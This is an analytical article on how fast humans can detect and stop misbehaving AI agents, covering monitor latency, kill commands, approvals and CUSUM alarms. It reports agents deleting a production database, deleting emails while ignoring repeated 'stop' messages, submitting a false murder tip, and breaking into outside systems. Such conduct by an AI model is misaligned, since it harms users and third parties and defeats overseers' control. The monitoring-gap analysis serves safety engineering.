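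All the pilots still recovered safely, losing an average of 1,693 feet when surprised and 1,508 when not. They probably responded more slowly partly because they had to look back at the displays, and Landman and colleagues warn that the distraction may have affected measures such as response time and altitude loss. Many pilots also missed parts of the procedure even when they expected the stall, so their training had not made them fully proficient. Better-trained pilots might cope better with surprise.

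The surprised pilots in the experiment were slower and less orderly, and Landman and colleagues attribute the disorder to having to replace one understanding of the situation with another. One pilot said he had to think for a moment before regaining control. If he had acted sooner, he could have acted on the wrong understanding, and the experiment does not show that hurrying would have helped the surprised pilots.

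### Pausing on purpose

Some airlines train pilots to take that moment deliberately. Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery from startle and surprise*, surveyed 239 pilots at a European airline that introduced such a pause, the "Reset Method", in 2017. The method is meant for both startle, a fast, involuntary reaction to something intense such as the bang of a lightning strike, and surprise, which comes from a mismatch with expectations and lasts longer. The pilot announces a reset, presses back into the seat, breathes slowly, tenses and relaxes the arms and shoulders, and checks how the other pilot is doing.

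In the airline's procedure, pilots first protect themselves, for example with an oxygen mask, and get the flight path under control. They then do the reset, and only afterwards call out what they observe and identify the failure.

Of the 217 pilots who had experienced startle or surprise, 85 (39%) had used the method, and 71 of those found it moderately or very useful. The 132 who had not used it gave these reasons, among others:

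- 42% were unfamiliar with it, in some cases because the event happened before the airline introduced it;
- 17% had to act urgently;
- 12% were not really that startled;
- 10% did not recognise that they were startled or surprised;
- 7% forgot.

Only 5% expected the method not to help. Vlaskamp and colleagues describe a "startle paradox", in which the pause is hardest to use when it would help most. Stress creates a strong urge to act and can keep people from recognising that they are stressed.

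The pilots rated the pausing method most useful after a lightning strike or a failure without a clear cause. They rated it least useful in a group of situations that included a rejected take-off, an emergency descent, an automation surprise and an upset (an abnormal attitude or speed, such as a stall). For an upset, about one in ten thought the method would be impossible to apply, and a similar share expected it to do harm.

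These are opinions, and the survey did not measure whether pilots who paused made better decisions. Only about 7% of the airline's pilots responded, and instructors made up 35% of the sample, compared with about 20% of all pilots at the airline. Vlaskamp and colleagues cite simulator studies in which similar methods improved how pilots gathered information and made decisions, although one method was complicated enough to be distracting.

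Reacting faster helps when the first step is the same whatever the cause, as in a stall, but it can make things worse when the right step depends on the cause. The operators at Three Mile Island cut the emergency water within five minutes, and a slower crew would have done less harm. The airline's procedure covers both cases by having pilots stabilise the aircraft at once and take their time over the diagnosis.

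An engineer can do the same with an agent that is at a safe stopping point. She can pause it as soon as something looks wrong, then take her time deciding whether to correct it or roll it back.

### Do people supervising AI agents make the same mistakes?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 only partly reproduce the aviation findings. People supervising agents overlook errors when nothing draws attention to them, and they often stay confident. But a search found no experiments that timed how long people take to notice an error while an agent is still working.

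In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it failed a visible check, and in two it contained a silent defect that passed the check. Although the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions, they fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants left the defect unfixed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

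Inattention alone does not explain these misses. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants made at least one check beyond the required one. In 35, they produced evidence that could have exposed the defect, such as a wrong result on the screen, but in five of those they misinterpreted it, like pilots who look at a mode label and misread it. More often, the checks were too general to expose the defect.

One result fits the explanation based on lapses better. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. A single success may have made them relax again. However, the second figure comes from only six people, and overall participants caught about 40% of silent defects both before and after seeing a visible failure.

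Participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they recognised the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This does not show that taking longer helped them find it, since repairing the defect also took time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new interface with 12 people who reviewed the finished work of a web-browsing agent. The interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who found an error did so in 230 seconds on average, compared with 271 in the ordinary interface, but overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% against 73%. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their answer than with the ordinary interface. With so few participants, none of these differences is certain.

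Other studies come closer to live supervision. In an earlier test by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people ran three agent tasks at once. One task was to compare the prices of an aquarium's annual passes and daily tickets. In six runs the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six people noticed. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay less. Two participants noticed, one because the system prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

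Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, showed 22 people recordings of an agent using websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with pre-ticked boxes. Viewers could pause the recording, or skip ahead to show they disagreed. They tended to step in at the first unexpected action, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and otherwise went along with the agent. Pilots also tend to notice trouble when the aircraft does something unexpected. Eight viewers said they switched back and forth between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

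Stepping in early did help. Tang and colleagues report that people supervising the agent avoided 10 of the 16 kinds of manipulation more often than people working alone, did equally well on four and did worse on two. The supervisors often succeeded by ending the task when the agent did something odd, without recognising the manipulation, much as a pilot can lower the nose in a stall before knowing what caused it. Some of those stops may have been unnecessary, and the study did not test what happens when stopping itself causes damage.

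Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, observe that controlled studies of AI oversight mostly use artificial checking tasks and indirect measures. This matters for timing because people checking finished work have no limited window in which to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must assess agents while they run, since reviewing their output does not reliably catch errors. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classes 60 of 695 real incidents as having "no timely intervention", because the chance to intervene passed before anyone could use it.

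To compare supervisors of agents with pilots or reactor crews, researchers would have to introduce an error at a known moment in a live run and record when the supervisor notices it, what they do first and whether that works. Supervisors of agents could well do worse than pilots, because an aircraft in the wrong mode soon flies somewhere it shouldn't, while an agent's error may have no visible effect for days. In the migration, the website runs normally on the new database while the agent deletes the old one, and the first sign of a problem may be a customer asking what happened to an order.

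## When does a command to stop an AI agent arrive too late?

Noticing trouble is only the first delay. The engineer then has to work out what is wrong and decide to stop the agent, her command has to reach it, and the agent has to halt. The stop is in time if:

detection + diagnosis + decision + transmission + halting < time window

Each part begins where the previous one ends:

- Detection runs from the first sign of trouble until someone sees it. If the sign is a line in a log, detection lasts until somebody reads the log.
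- Diagnosis lasts until that person understands enough to know that the agent should stop.
- Decision covers choosing to stop the agent and getting any permission this requires.
- Transmission is the time the command takes to reach whatever will carry it out.
- Halting ends when the agent's actions stop having effects, which can be later than the moment when the agent itself stops.

In the migration, the engineer decided at once and her command arrived almost instantly, so the total was 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 5 minutes, but the window was only four minutes. An alert that she could understand in one minute instead of three would have cut the total to three minutes and saved the records, while a faster connection would have made no difference. If company policy had required her to spend ten minutes reaching a manager first, no improvement to the other four parts could have helped.

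Where a pause is safe, pausing the agent before the three-minute diagnosis would have cut the total time from five minutes to two.

Delays also vary from one occasion to the next, so it is safer to compare the window with a slow response than with an average one, as the nuclear standard does.

### What an agent does in 30 minutes

An agent keeps acting during the delay before someone stops it. Suppose a monitoring system takes 30 minutes to raise an alert and the agent takes one action every three seconds, though some actions take much longer in practice. The agent completes 1,800 / 3 = 600 actions before anyone is alerted, and another 100 if the person who receives the alert needs five minutes to stop it.

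To limit the number of actions to ten, the company would have to cut the total delay to 30 seconds or slow the agent to one action every three minutes. Most of the 600 actions would probably be harmless, such as opening a file or running a test, but a single deletion can cause harm.

The 30-minute figure comes from OpenAI. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, uses it in a model of a typical AI developer and cites OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors the coding agents that its own staff use. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of the session ending.

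The delay was therefore measured from the end of the session, however early the agent went wrong. If an agent makes a mistake in the first minute of a two-hour session, the review may come almost two and a half hours later. At the same illustrative rate, the agent has by then completed all 2,400 of the session's actions, leaving nothing in that session to stop. The figure of 600 applies if the agent goes straight on to another session, or if other copies are making the same mistake. Long sessions are common. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic has reported that its staff often gave one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview, tasks lasting hours or a day.

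It is also unclear whether a human has reviewed the case after 30 minutes. Carlucci and colleagues treat the 30 minutes as the time until a human reviews the case. SecurityBrief describes it as the time until the automated system has finished its review, in which case a person would see the case later.

OpenAI has since changed the system. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 29 October 2026) describes four automated layers that run in order before people respond: probes that look for warning signs in the model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. The 30-minute figure comes from the older system, so it is an example of scale rather than OpenAI's current delay. The new design could be faster or slower, because a probe can in principle raise a flag within seconds, but every layer between the flag and a person takes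 time.

### The late kill command

Carlucci and colleagues analysed a generic AI company whose engineers use an agent to write code. They define loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably limit, check, halt or reverse the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

They combined STPA with two related methods. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check companies' published safety policies for missing controllers and missing feedback. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to look for ways ordinary variation in people's work can add up to harm even when nothing breaks.

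In the STPA part, a safety team can issue a "kill" command, which ends one running copy of the agent. One unsafe control action is issuing this command too late, after the agent has produced harmful output. Carlucci and colleagues highlight two causes. The team may correctly see that it should stop the agent, but a slow procedure may delay it, which lengthens the decision. Or the warning may wait in a queue or get lost on its way to the team, which lengthens detection.

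The full list of scenarios gives two more causes. A large volume of routine data can hide the warning, which also delays detection. Other automated systems may have started using the harmful output before the command arrives. Suppose the agent writes a faulty program and another system installs it on customers' machines a minute later. Stopping the agent after two minutes doesn't protect those customers, because the command had to arrive before the installation began.

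In the STECA part, Carlucci and colleagues found another possible source of delay. Published policies mention pausing or restricting a model but do not name anyone with the authority to do so, although they do name an executive who can approve a temporary internal release before a full audit is complete. The researchers acknowledge that companies may well have assigned the power to pause without publishing it. If companies haven't assigned it, staff will have to settle who has the authority while the agent is still running.

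#### A warning after the merge

The FRAM part describes a warning that can arrive after the decision it should inform. After an agent writes code, an engineer submits it for review, and a reviewer decides whether to merge it into the code the whole company shares. A monitor separately examines the agent's session after it ends and gives it a risk score, so the score may arrive after the reviewer has merged the code. In that case, the reviewer relies mainly on the engineer's endorsement, the agent's own explanation of the code and the company's standing rules.

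If the reviewer takes 10 minutes and the monitor takes 30, the score arrives 20 minutes late. Making the reviewer faster or more careful would not fix this. The company could instead block the merge until the score arrives, which delays each change by 20 minutes, or block only the release to customers, which often comes later anyway.

#### What to measure

Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies regularly report their "alert-to-intervention latency", the time between an alert and the intervention. The public would see summary figures, and an auditor would get the full data in confidence because the details could help an attacker. This would be a clear improvement on published policies, which can list a kill command but not how long it takes to use.

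However, the measure starts at the alert, so a company that takes two months to detect a problem and five minutes to respond would report five minutes. The result also depends on whether the measurement ends when someone sends the command or when the agent halts. A more useful report would give three separate times (first sign to alert, alert to command, and command to halt) and include the slowest cases as well as the average.

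#### How far to trust the analysis

The study has no operational data, so it does not show how often kill commands come late or how long they take. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed the company they studied from public documents, and real companies may have unpublished controls. The results also depend on judgement, and the researchers expect other analysts would have drawn different control loops and found different hazards. A language model generated about 250 scenarios, which the team checked, and a second copy of the model grouped them into a shorter list. The researchers describe this list as a set of candidates and decline to rank them by likelihood or severity.

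Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, reach similar conclusions about delay. (STAMP is the theory of accidents on which STPA is based.) They add that depending on an AI system can lead people to withdraw it late, even when they know they should. Taking the system offline may cost revenue, interrupt a service or embarrass whoever championed it. These concerns can delay the decision by weeks, though they don't slow the command itself.

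Their worked example is an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an agent to search chat messages for bomb threats. When people planning attacks change how they communicate, the agency decides to change what the agent looks for. Testing and approval delay the update, and the agent misses threats in the meantime. The example is plausible but invented, and it covers only a simple arrangement with a human controller. One researcher, Sean Fillingham, worked on both studies, so their agreement is not fully independent.

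Barrett and colleagues also consider systems that act faster than their controllers can react. The controller then has to predict what the system will do and act in advance, but predictions about a complex and fast AI system may be poor.

### Where the time went in three incidents

Real incidents from 2026 show delays in different parts of the sum.

| Incident | Where the time went | Would a faster human response have helped? |
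|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes PocketOS's database, April | The window was nine seconds at most | No |
| An agent deletes Summer Yue's emails, February | Transmission or halting: stop messages failed for at least a minute | Only slightly, because she objected within about a minute of her first question |
| An agent sends police a false murder tip, July | Detection: 72 days | Not without earlier detection |

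#### PocketOS: no time to react

In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, had an agent working on a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, met an obstacle and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database. Jer Crane, the head of PocketOS, wrote that the agent did this entirely on its own initiative, Tom's Hardware reported.

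Crane, posting on X as lifeof_jer, gave a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. A single request to Railway deleted the database and all volume-level backups in nine seconds.

Nine seconds would be too short even for someone watching. Trained reactor crews took about seven seconds on average to respond to the clearest alarms. In nine seconds, a PocketOS engineer would have had to notice the request, realise that it concerned the live database and stop it.

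The window for stopping the agent may have been even shorter. The agent deleted everything with one request, and Railway might still have carried it out if someone had stopped the agent after sending it. The last reliable moment to intervene was therefore before the agent sent the request. Someone could have become suspicious earlier, when the agent met the obstacle, but agents often meet obstacles and usually get past them harmlessly.

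Sources differ on the date of the deletion. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, is listed under 27 April. Crane's post, dated to 25 April by its identification number, places the deletion on the previous afternoon, 24 April. The OECD entry, whose summary is labelled as AI-generated, also puts the outage at 30 hours.

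#### The inbox: a stop that did not work

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, used OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers and message from their phones. She asked it to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. It began deleting emails anyway.

Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and describes a screenshot of her conversation with the agent. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 to stop, and at 6:03 to stop again, in capitals. The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping until it had cleared everything old. Yue could not stop it from her phone and ran to the Mac mini it was running on. In a later message to the agent, quoted in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing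 a Bomb'*, she wrote that it stopped only when she ended all the processes on the machine.

The first three parts of the sum were short. Yue noticed the deletions while they were happening, and about a minute passed between her question and her first objection. Her messages then failed for at least another minute, and running to the computer took more time. With a stop button that worked from her phone, she would probably have lost far fewer emails. The number she lost is uncertain. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) gives it as hundreds, again in an AI-generated summary.

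That entry describes the agent as ignoring a safety rule that Yue had set, but she explains that her instruction not to act was lost during compaction, in which an agent's program shortens its record of the conversation to fit the model's limit. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, unlike the small test inbox on which the agent had worked well. The model may therefore no longer have had the rule.

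Compaction explains why the deletions began, but not why Yue's stop messages failed, since she sent those afterwards. Some agent programs hold new messages in a queue until the current series of actions ends. If hers did, the model would not have seen the messages in time. Alternatively, the model may have received them and carried on. The screenshot is compatible with both explanations. A queue would be a transmission failure, which is simple to fix in the program, whereas continuing after reading "stop" would be a halting failure, which is harder to fix.

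#### The police tip: nobody was looking

On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness who had seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page did not contain a description.

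Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes at length from the report Anthropic published on 9 October. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. The report also covers cases in which Claude models exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions to reach data available only for a fee.

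According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after it was sent. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), they objected to how long the company took to report the incident. But most of that time passed before Anthropic found the tip, and the report came out 11 days afterwards.

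Even the faster, 30-minute review would not have prevented the tip either, because an agent probably takes less than a minute to fill in a short form. But the review would have let Anthropic warn the police the same night, before a detective could spend time on the tip. In the end, nobody investigated it. The police said the tip had been marked as spam, but Novaknown reports that the tip entered police records and only the email announcing it went to spam.

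Anthropic's other cases took even longer to discover. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported on 30 July that models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity exercises, beginning in April. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a further case from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic's first search had covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch, which staff found while preparing material for METR, an independent AI evaluator.

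In these cases, the evidence was in Anthropic's records for months. Detection was slow because nobody had searched the right records, and quicker diagnosis or a better stop command would not have sped it up.

### Stopping an agent from outside the model

Yue's two ways of stopping OpenClaw depend on different things. A chat message is only input to the model, so it works only if the model receives it and responds by ending the run. If the program is waiting for a long command to finish, the model doesn't receive the message until then. If the model misreads the message or gives more weight to finishing its task, the run continues.

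Ending the process on the machine works no matter how the model responds, because nothing is left to carry out its commands. Revoking the agent's access doesn't depend on the model's response either. But stopping an agent from outside has its own weaknesses, and several appear in Carlucci and colleagues' list of scenarios.

| Way to stop the agent | What has to work | How it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
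| Send a chat message | The program passes it on during the run, and the model complies | The message waits in a queue, or the model carries on |
| End the program on its machine | Someone can reach the right machine and the right copy of the agent | Other processes that the agent started keep running |
| Revoke passwords or permissions | The database or service checks them at each request | The agent still holds a temporary pass from before the change |
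| Cut the network connection | The agent needs the network to do harm | Requests that it has already sent still go through |

Combining methods of stopping an agent covers more of these failures. For example, ending the program and revoking its access also blocks a leftover process that tries to use the same password. Carlucci and colleagues recommend similar external measures, including cutting off the network, when an ordinary shutdown does not work.

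Stopping an agent from outside is usually more abrupt than sending it a message. A model that complies with a message can finish its current step and report where it got to, but a process that ends in the middle of a transfer can't do either. So a person with a few minutes to spare may reasonably send a message first, but should decide in advance how long to wait. The STPA table by Carlucci and colleagues includes a late intervention in which an engineer kills the agent only after it has refused several commands. Yue spent at least two minutes sending messages before she turned to the machine, while the agent kept deleting emails.

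The outside stop also has to be within reach. Yue's was on a computer elsewhere in the house. If Yue could have ended the process directly from the phone, the command would have arrived in a second or two, without a run to the computer.

### Windows too short for people

Response times from reactors, cockpits and these incidents suggest rough limits, though nobody has timed people stopping live agents. With less than about ten seconds to act, no one can reliably stop an agent. With between ten seconds and a few minutes, a person can do it if they are already watching, have a stop that works immediately, and can use it before diagnosing the problem. A 30-minute review can prevent only harm that takes longer than 30 minutes to develop.

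When the window is too short for people to step in, however fast they are, a safeguard has to be in place before the agent acts. It can make the harmful action impossible, check the action before it runs, or delay its effect. PocketOS could have given the agent a password that worked only in the staging environment. Railway could have held the deletion for an hour, which would have given people an hour to stop it instead of nine seconds.

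AI companies use such safeguards alongside monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, lists sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, and safeguards that block actions. After the police tip, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour.

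Carlucci and colleagues say that for any action that matters to safety, oversight has to detect and intervene faster than the agent can act. If it can't, the company should slow the agent down or hold back its outputs until oversight catches up.

Holding every potentially harmful action for review would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Suppose one action in 100 could do serious harm, and each of these waits 30 minutes for a review. An agent that takes one action every three seconds would work for five minutes and then wait for 30, so it would run at about a seventh of its normal speed. Holding only the actions that nobody can undo would slow the agent much less, and so would replacing the review with a check that takes seconds, if the check is accurate enough.

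All these safeguards depend on someone identifying the dangerous action in advance, which is difficult. PocketOS's agent was working on a test copy, where a deletion would normally do little harm, and Anthropic's list of forbidden actions did not mention forms. Broad limits protect against such oversights better than lists do. A test browser that could read outside websites but not send anything to them would have blocked the false tip, even if nobody at Anthropic had thought of police forms.

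## When does a correction, a stop or an approval come too early?

An engineer who once stopped an agent too late may want to stop the next one at the first sign of trouble, which can interrupt it halfway through linked steps or end a run in which nothing was wrong. Approvals can also come too early, when the facts that would justify them don't exist yet or change before the agent acts.

### Stopping before a safe stopping point

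The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state" (European Commission, *Article 14*). A stop button that leaves the system in an unsafe state would not satisfy the Act.

The rule doesn't apply yet because an amendment postponed it. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the rule was due to take effect. According to the National Law Review, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI inside other products, such as medical devices, Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028. An agent that moves a shop's customer records would probably not count as high-risk.

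Article 14 doesn't define a safe state. Whether a state is safe depends on the task and on more than the agent itself. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares the places where someone can interrupt an agent, down to the power supply, and concludes that no interruption undoes what the agent has already done outside its own environment. Cutting the power may also corrupt the logs that record how far the agent had got.

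*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework that generates safety tests for agents, describes how an agent should pause. The agent should check for the latest control signal, make no further changes, hold or cancel queued operations, save a checkpoint, report its status and wait for explicit permission to resume. It fails the test if it carries out one more queued operation before pausing, or acknowledges the pause but keeps calling tools.

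Agent software sometimes reports a stop before the action has ended. In a test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), someone interrupted a 30-second command. The harness, which is the program that runs the model in a loop, immediately reported the command as aborted, but in all three attempts the command ran to the end and had its full effect. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found similar faults in current agent frameworks, where a tool can still take effect after the framework has reported the run as cancelled or timed out. An engineer who trusts such a report will wrongly believe that the agent didn't complete the step.

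Waiting for a safe stopping point lengthens the intervention delay. If the traffic switch takes two minutes and the stop command arrives at a random moment during it, the wait is one minute on average and two at most. Whether to wait depends on what the agent does in the meantime. In the migration, customers would use a faulty copy for up to two minutes, but the old database would survive as long as the agent halted before the deletion. There is no reason to wait when an agent is sending wrong emails one at a time, because each email is a complete action and every further one does harm.

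Designers can avoid much of this conflict by keeping blocks of linked steps short. If all the web servers read the database's address from one shared setting, the agent can switch them with a single change and can be stopped safely at almost any moment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends slowing, pausing, isolating or redirecting the agent as options between doing nothing and ending the run.

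### Approving before the facts are settled

If the engineer approves the deletion while the check is still running, she is guessing that it will pass. Even if she waits for the result, her approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts on it.

How fast an approval goes stale depends on how often the relevant facts change. If they change at random, once an hour on average, the probability that an approval is stale after *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*). That is 15% after ten minutes and over 99% after six hours.

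Agents face the same problem with their own checks. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks in which an agent uses at least two tools, for example to read a calendar and then book a meeting. In 56 of them, the agent could act on information that had changed since it checked. The gap between two such tool calls averaged 1.7 seconds in one test environment, and fusing them into a single operation cut it to 0.07 seconds. If the data changed once an hour, a change would fall within a 1.7-second gap about once in 2,000 times. A gap that short matters mainly when an attacker times a change to fall within it, or when the data change constantly. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites work on ten open-source browser agents showing that a web page can change after the agent plans an action and before it acts.

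Human approvals leave much longer gaps before the agent acts, and nobody can combine a person's decision and an action hours later into a single step. Several recent designs instead make the approval conditional on the facts behind it, and recheck those facts just before the agent acts.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) gives an example in which someone approves the payment of invoice 4711 and the company then blocks the supplier. Under the paper's proposed system, the approval covers only a particular target, change and state of the records, so blocking the supplier cancels it. The approval also expires, and the agent can use it only once, so a retry cannot pay the invoice twice.

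*Guarded Commits* (2026) applies a similar check to software changes. Before agents, the person who approved a change usually held the login that carried it out, which tied the approval to the action. Now an agent may hold the login while a human reviews the change somewhere else, so the change can go through without approval. The proposed system compares the recorded approval with the pending action just before the action runs.

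*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) tested such a design on 42 scripted cases. In 15 of them, a change after the approval made it invalid. The system held 14 of these actions and offset the effect of the one that had already gone through. The comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so it missed all 15. The test shows that the mechanism works on the cases its designers wrote, but it doesn't measure how often approvals become invalid in real companies.

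These systems can only react to changes that reach them. If an accountant learns by phone that a supplier is fraudulent and doesn't record it, the payment goes ahead. Someone also has to decide in advance which facts matter. For example, the engineer could approve the deletion on condition that the comparison found no mismatches, every web server uses the new database, and no order has entered the old one since the copy. She could give that approval even before the check, because the agent can't use it until all three conditions hold.

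### Stopping on weak evidence

The operators at Three Mile Island cut the emergency cooling early because they relied on one misleading reading. Waiting for more evidence makes such mistakes rarer but lets a real fault run longer. Statisticians study this trade-off as quickest change detection, where the goal is to detect a change in the pattern of a stream of observations as soon as possible.

Suppose a tool call fails in one step out of ten when an agent is working normally, and in half of all steps once it has gone wrong. One failed call means little, but several close together are suspicious. The standard method, CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), keeps a running score:

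new score = max(0, old score + ln(*p*₁ / *p*₀))

Here *p*₁ is the probability of the latest observation if the agent has gone wrong, and *p*₀ is its probability if all is well. A failed call adds ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 1.6 to the score, and a successful one subtracts 0.6. The score never falls below zero, so a long healthy stretch can't delay the alarm for a later fault. The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches ln(γ), where γ is the desired average number of steps between false alarms. For γ = 1,000 the threshold is 6.9, and five failed calls in a row always reach it.

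Once the fault has begun, the score rises on average by *D* per step. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much each observation tells the monitor about whether the fault is present. The expected delay is therefore roughly:

delay ≈ ln(γ) / *D*

In the example, *D* is about 0.5, so the delay is 6.9 / 0.5, or about 14 steps. The table gives the approximate delay for other values. According to *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (2026), Page introduced CUSUM in 1954, Lorden defined the worst-case delay in 1971, and Moustakides proved in 1986 that CUSUM is optimal by that measure.

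| Average steps between false alarms (γ) | *D* = 0.25 | *D* = 0.5 | *D* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 9 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 55 | 28 | 14 |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer, from one in 1,000 steps to one in a million, only doubles the delay, which can be worthwhile. At three seconds a step, a monitor with γ = 1,000 raises one false alarm per 50 minutes of healthy work, so an engineer with 20 agents would get one every two and a half minutes. With γ = 1,000,000 she would get one about every 42 hours, and the delay would grow from about 42 seconds to 83. Better evidence helps more, since doubling *D* halves the delay at any rate of false alarms.

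The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The monitor knows both patterns, the healthy one and the faulty one.
- Each observation is independent of the ones before it.
- The fault begins at one moment and then persists.
- False alarms are rare, because the formula is an approximation that improves as γ grows.

All of these assumptions are harder to meet with agents. Each step an agent takes depends on the previous ones, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the pattern after a change may itself keep shifting. When the failure is a single disastrous action, like the deletion at PocketOS, the monitor has no series of signals to add up.

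#### How real monitors compare

Real monitors are much slower than the formula suggests. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, applied the formula to detecting when a language model starts making things up, and measured the delay in tokens (words or parts of words). With γ = 100, the theoretical minimum was 1.3 tokens. The fastest detector caught only 24% of the false passages, and took 11.5 tokens to catch those. Most of the shortfall arose because the detector's score captured less than a quarter of the information in its input signals.

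*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested CUSUM alarms that were calibrated on an agent's healthy runs and went off when a run departed from that pattern. Alarms calibrated on one model and used on another went off on 75% of healthy runs and no longer distinguished good runs from bad ones. They worked well again after recalibration on the new model, so a company that swaps the model behind its agent can't keep the old alarm settings.

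Many failures also leave too little time to gather evidence. In a set of 771 failed runs that Dubey took from another project, 61% ended within three steps of the first error, and only 7% lasted nine or more steps after it. An alarm delayed by 14 steps would come too late for most of them. The monitor caught about 5% of the failures at a setting meant to limit false alarms to 5% of healthy runs.

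Checking facts directly worked better than statistical monitoring. On Dubey's own runs, a simple program checked whether the total an agent reported matched the tool results it had received, and whether the agent had made every required call. With both checks, the program caught 96% of failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17%. Such a program needs a task with a checkable answer, like the migration, where the records either match or don't.

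*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that decides when to abandon a coding agent's run. It looks for simple combinations of signs, such as a repeated action together with a failed tool call. Its evidence score starts at 1, rises when a combination appears and falls when none does. If the score reaches a set threshold, the monitor ends the run. This saved 34% of the tokens the agent would have used. The reported percentages imply that, of every 120 runs, the monitor stopped 29 of the 98 that would have failed and 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded. That may suit a company that wants to save computing costs, but it would be a poor trade if each lost success were worth more than the computing saved by stopping about ten failing runs early.

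### How much evidence is enough?

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *P* be the probability that the agent has gone wrong, *H* the harm that a stop would prevent and *C* the cost of stopping a healthy run. Stopping is worthwhile if *P* × *H* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *C*, which means:

*P* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If a fault would do $10,000 of damage and an unnecessary pause costs $100, the engineer should pause once the probability of a fault exceeds about 1%. If the agent is halfway through the traffic switch and an unnecessary pause would cost $5,000 in lost orders, the threshold rises to about 33%. So weak evidence often justifies a pause at a safe stopping point, but the engineer usually needs stronger evidence to pause the agent between stopping points.

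A correction can also derail a run that was going well. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested a small "critic" model that predicted whether an agent's run would fail. Given one step from a failing run and one from a successful run, it ranked the step from the failing run as riskier 94% of the time. When it predicted failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again, or added a warning that failure was likely.

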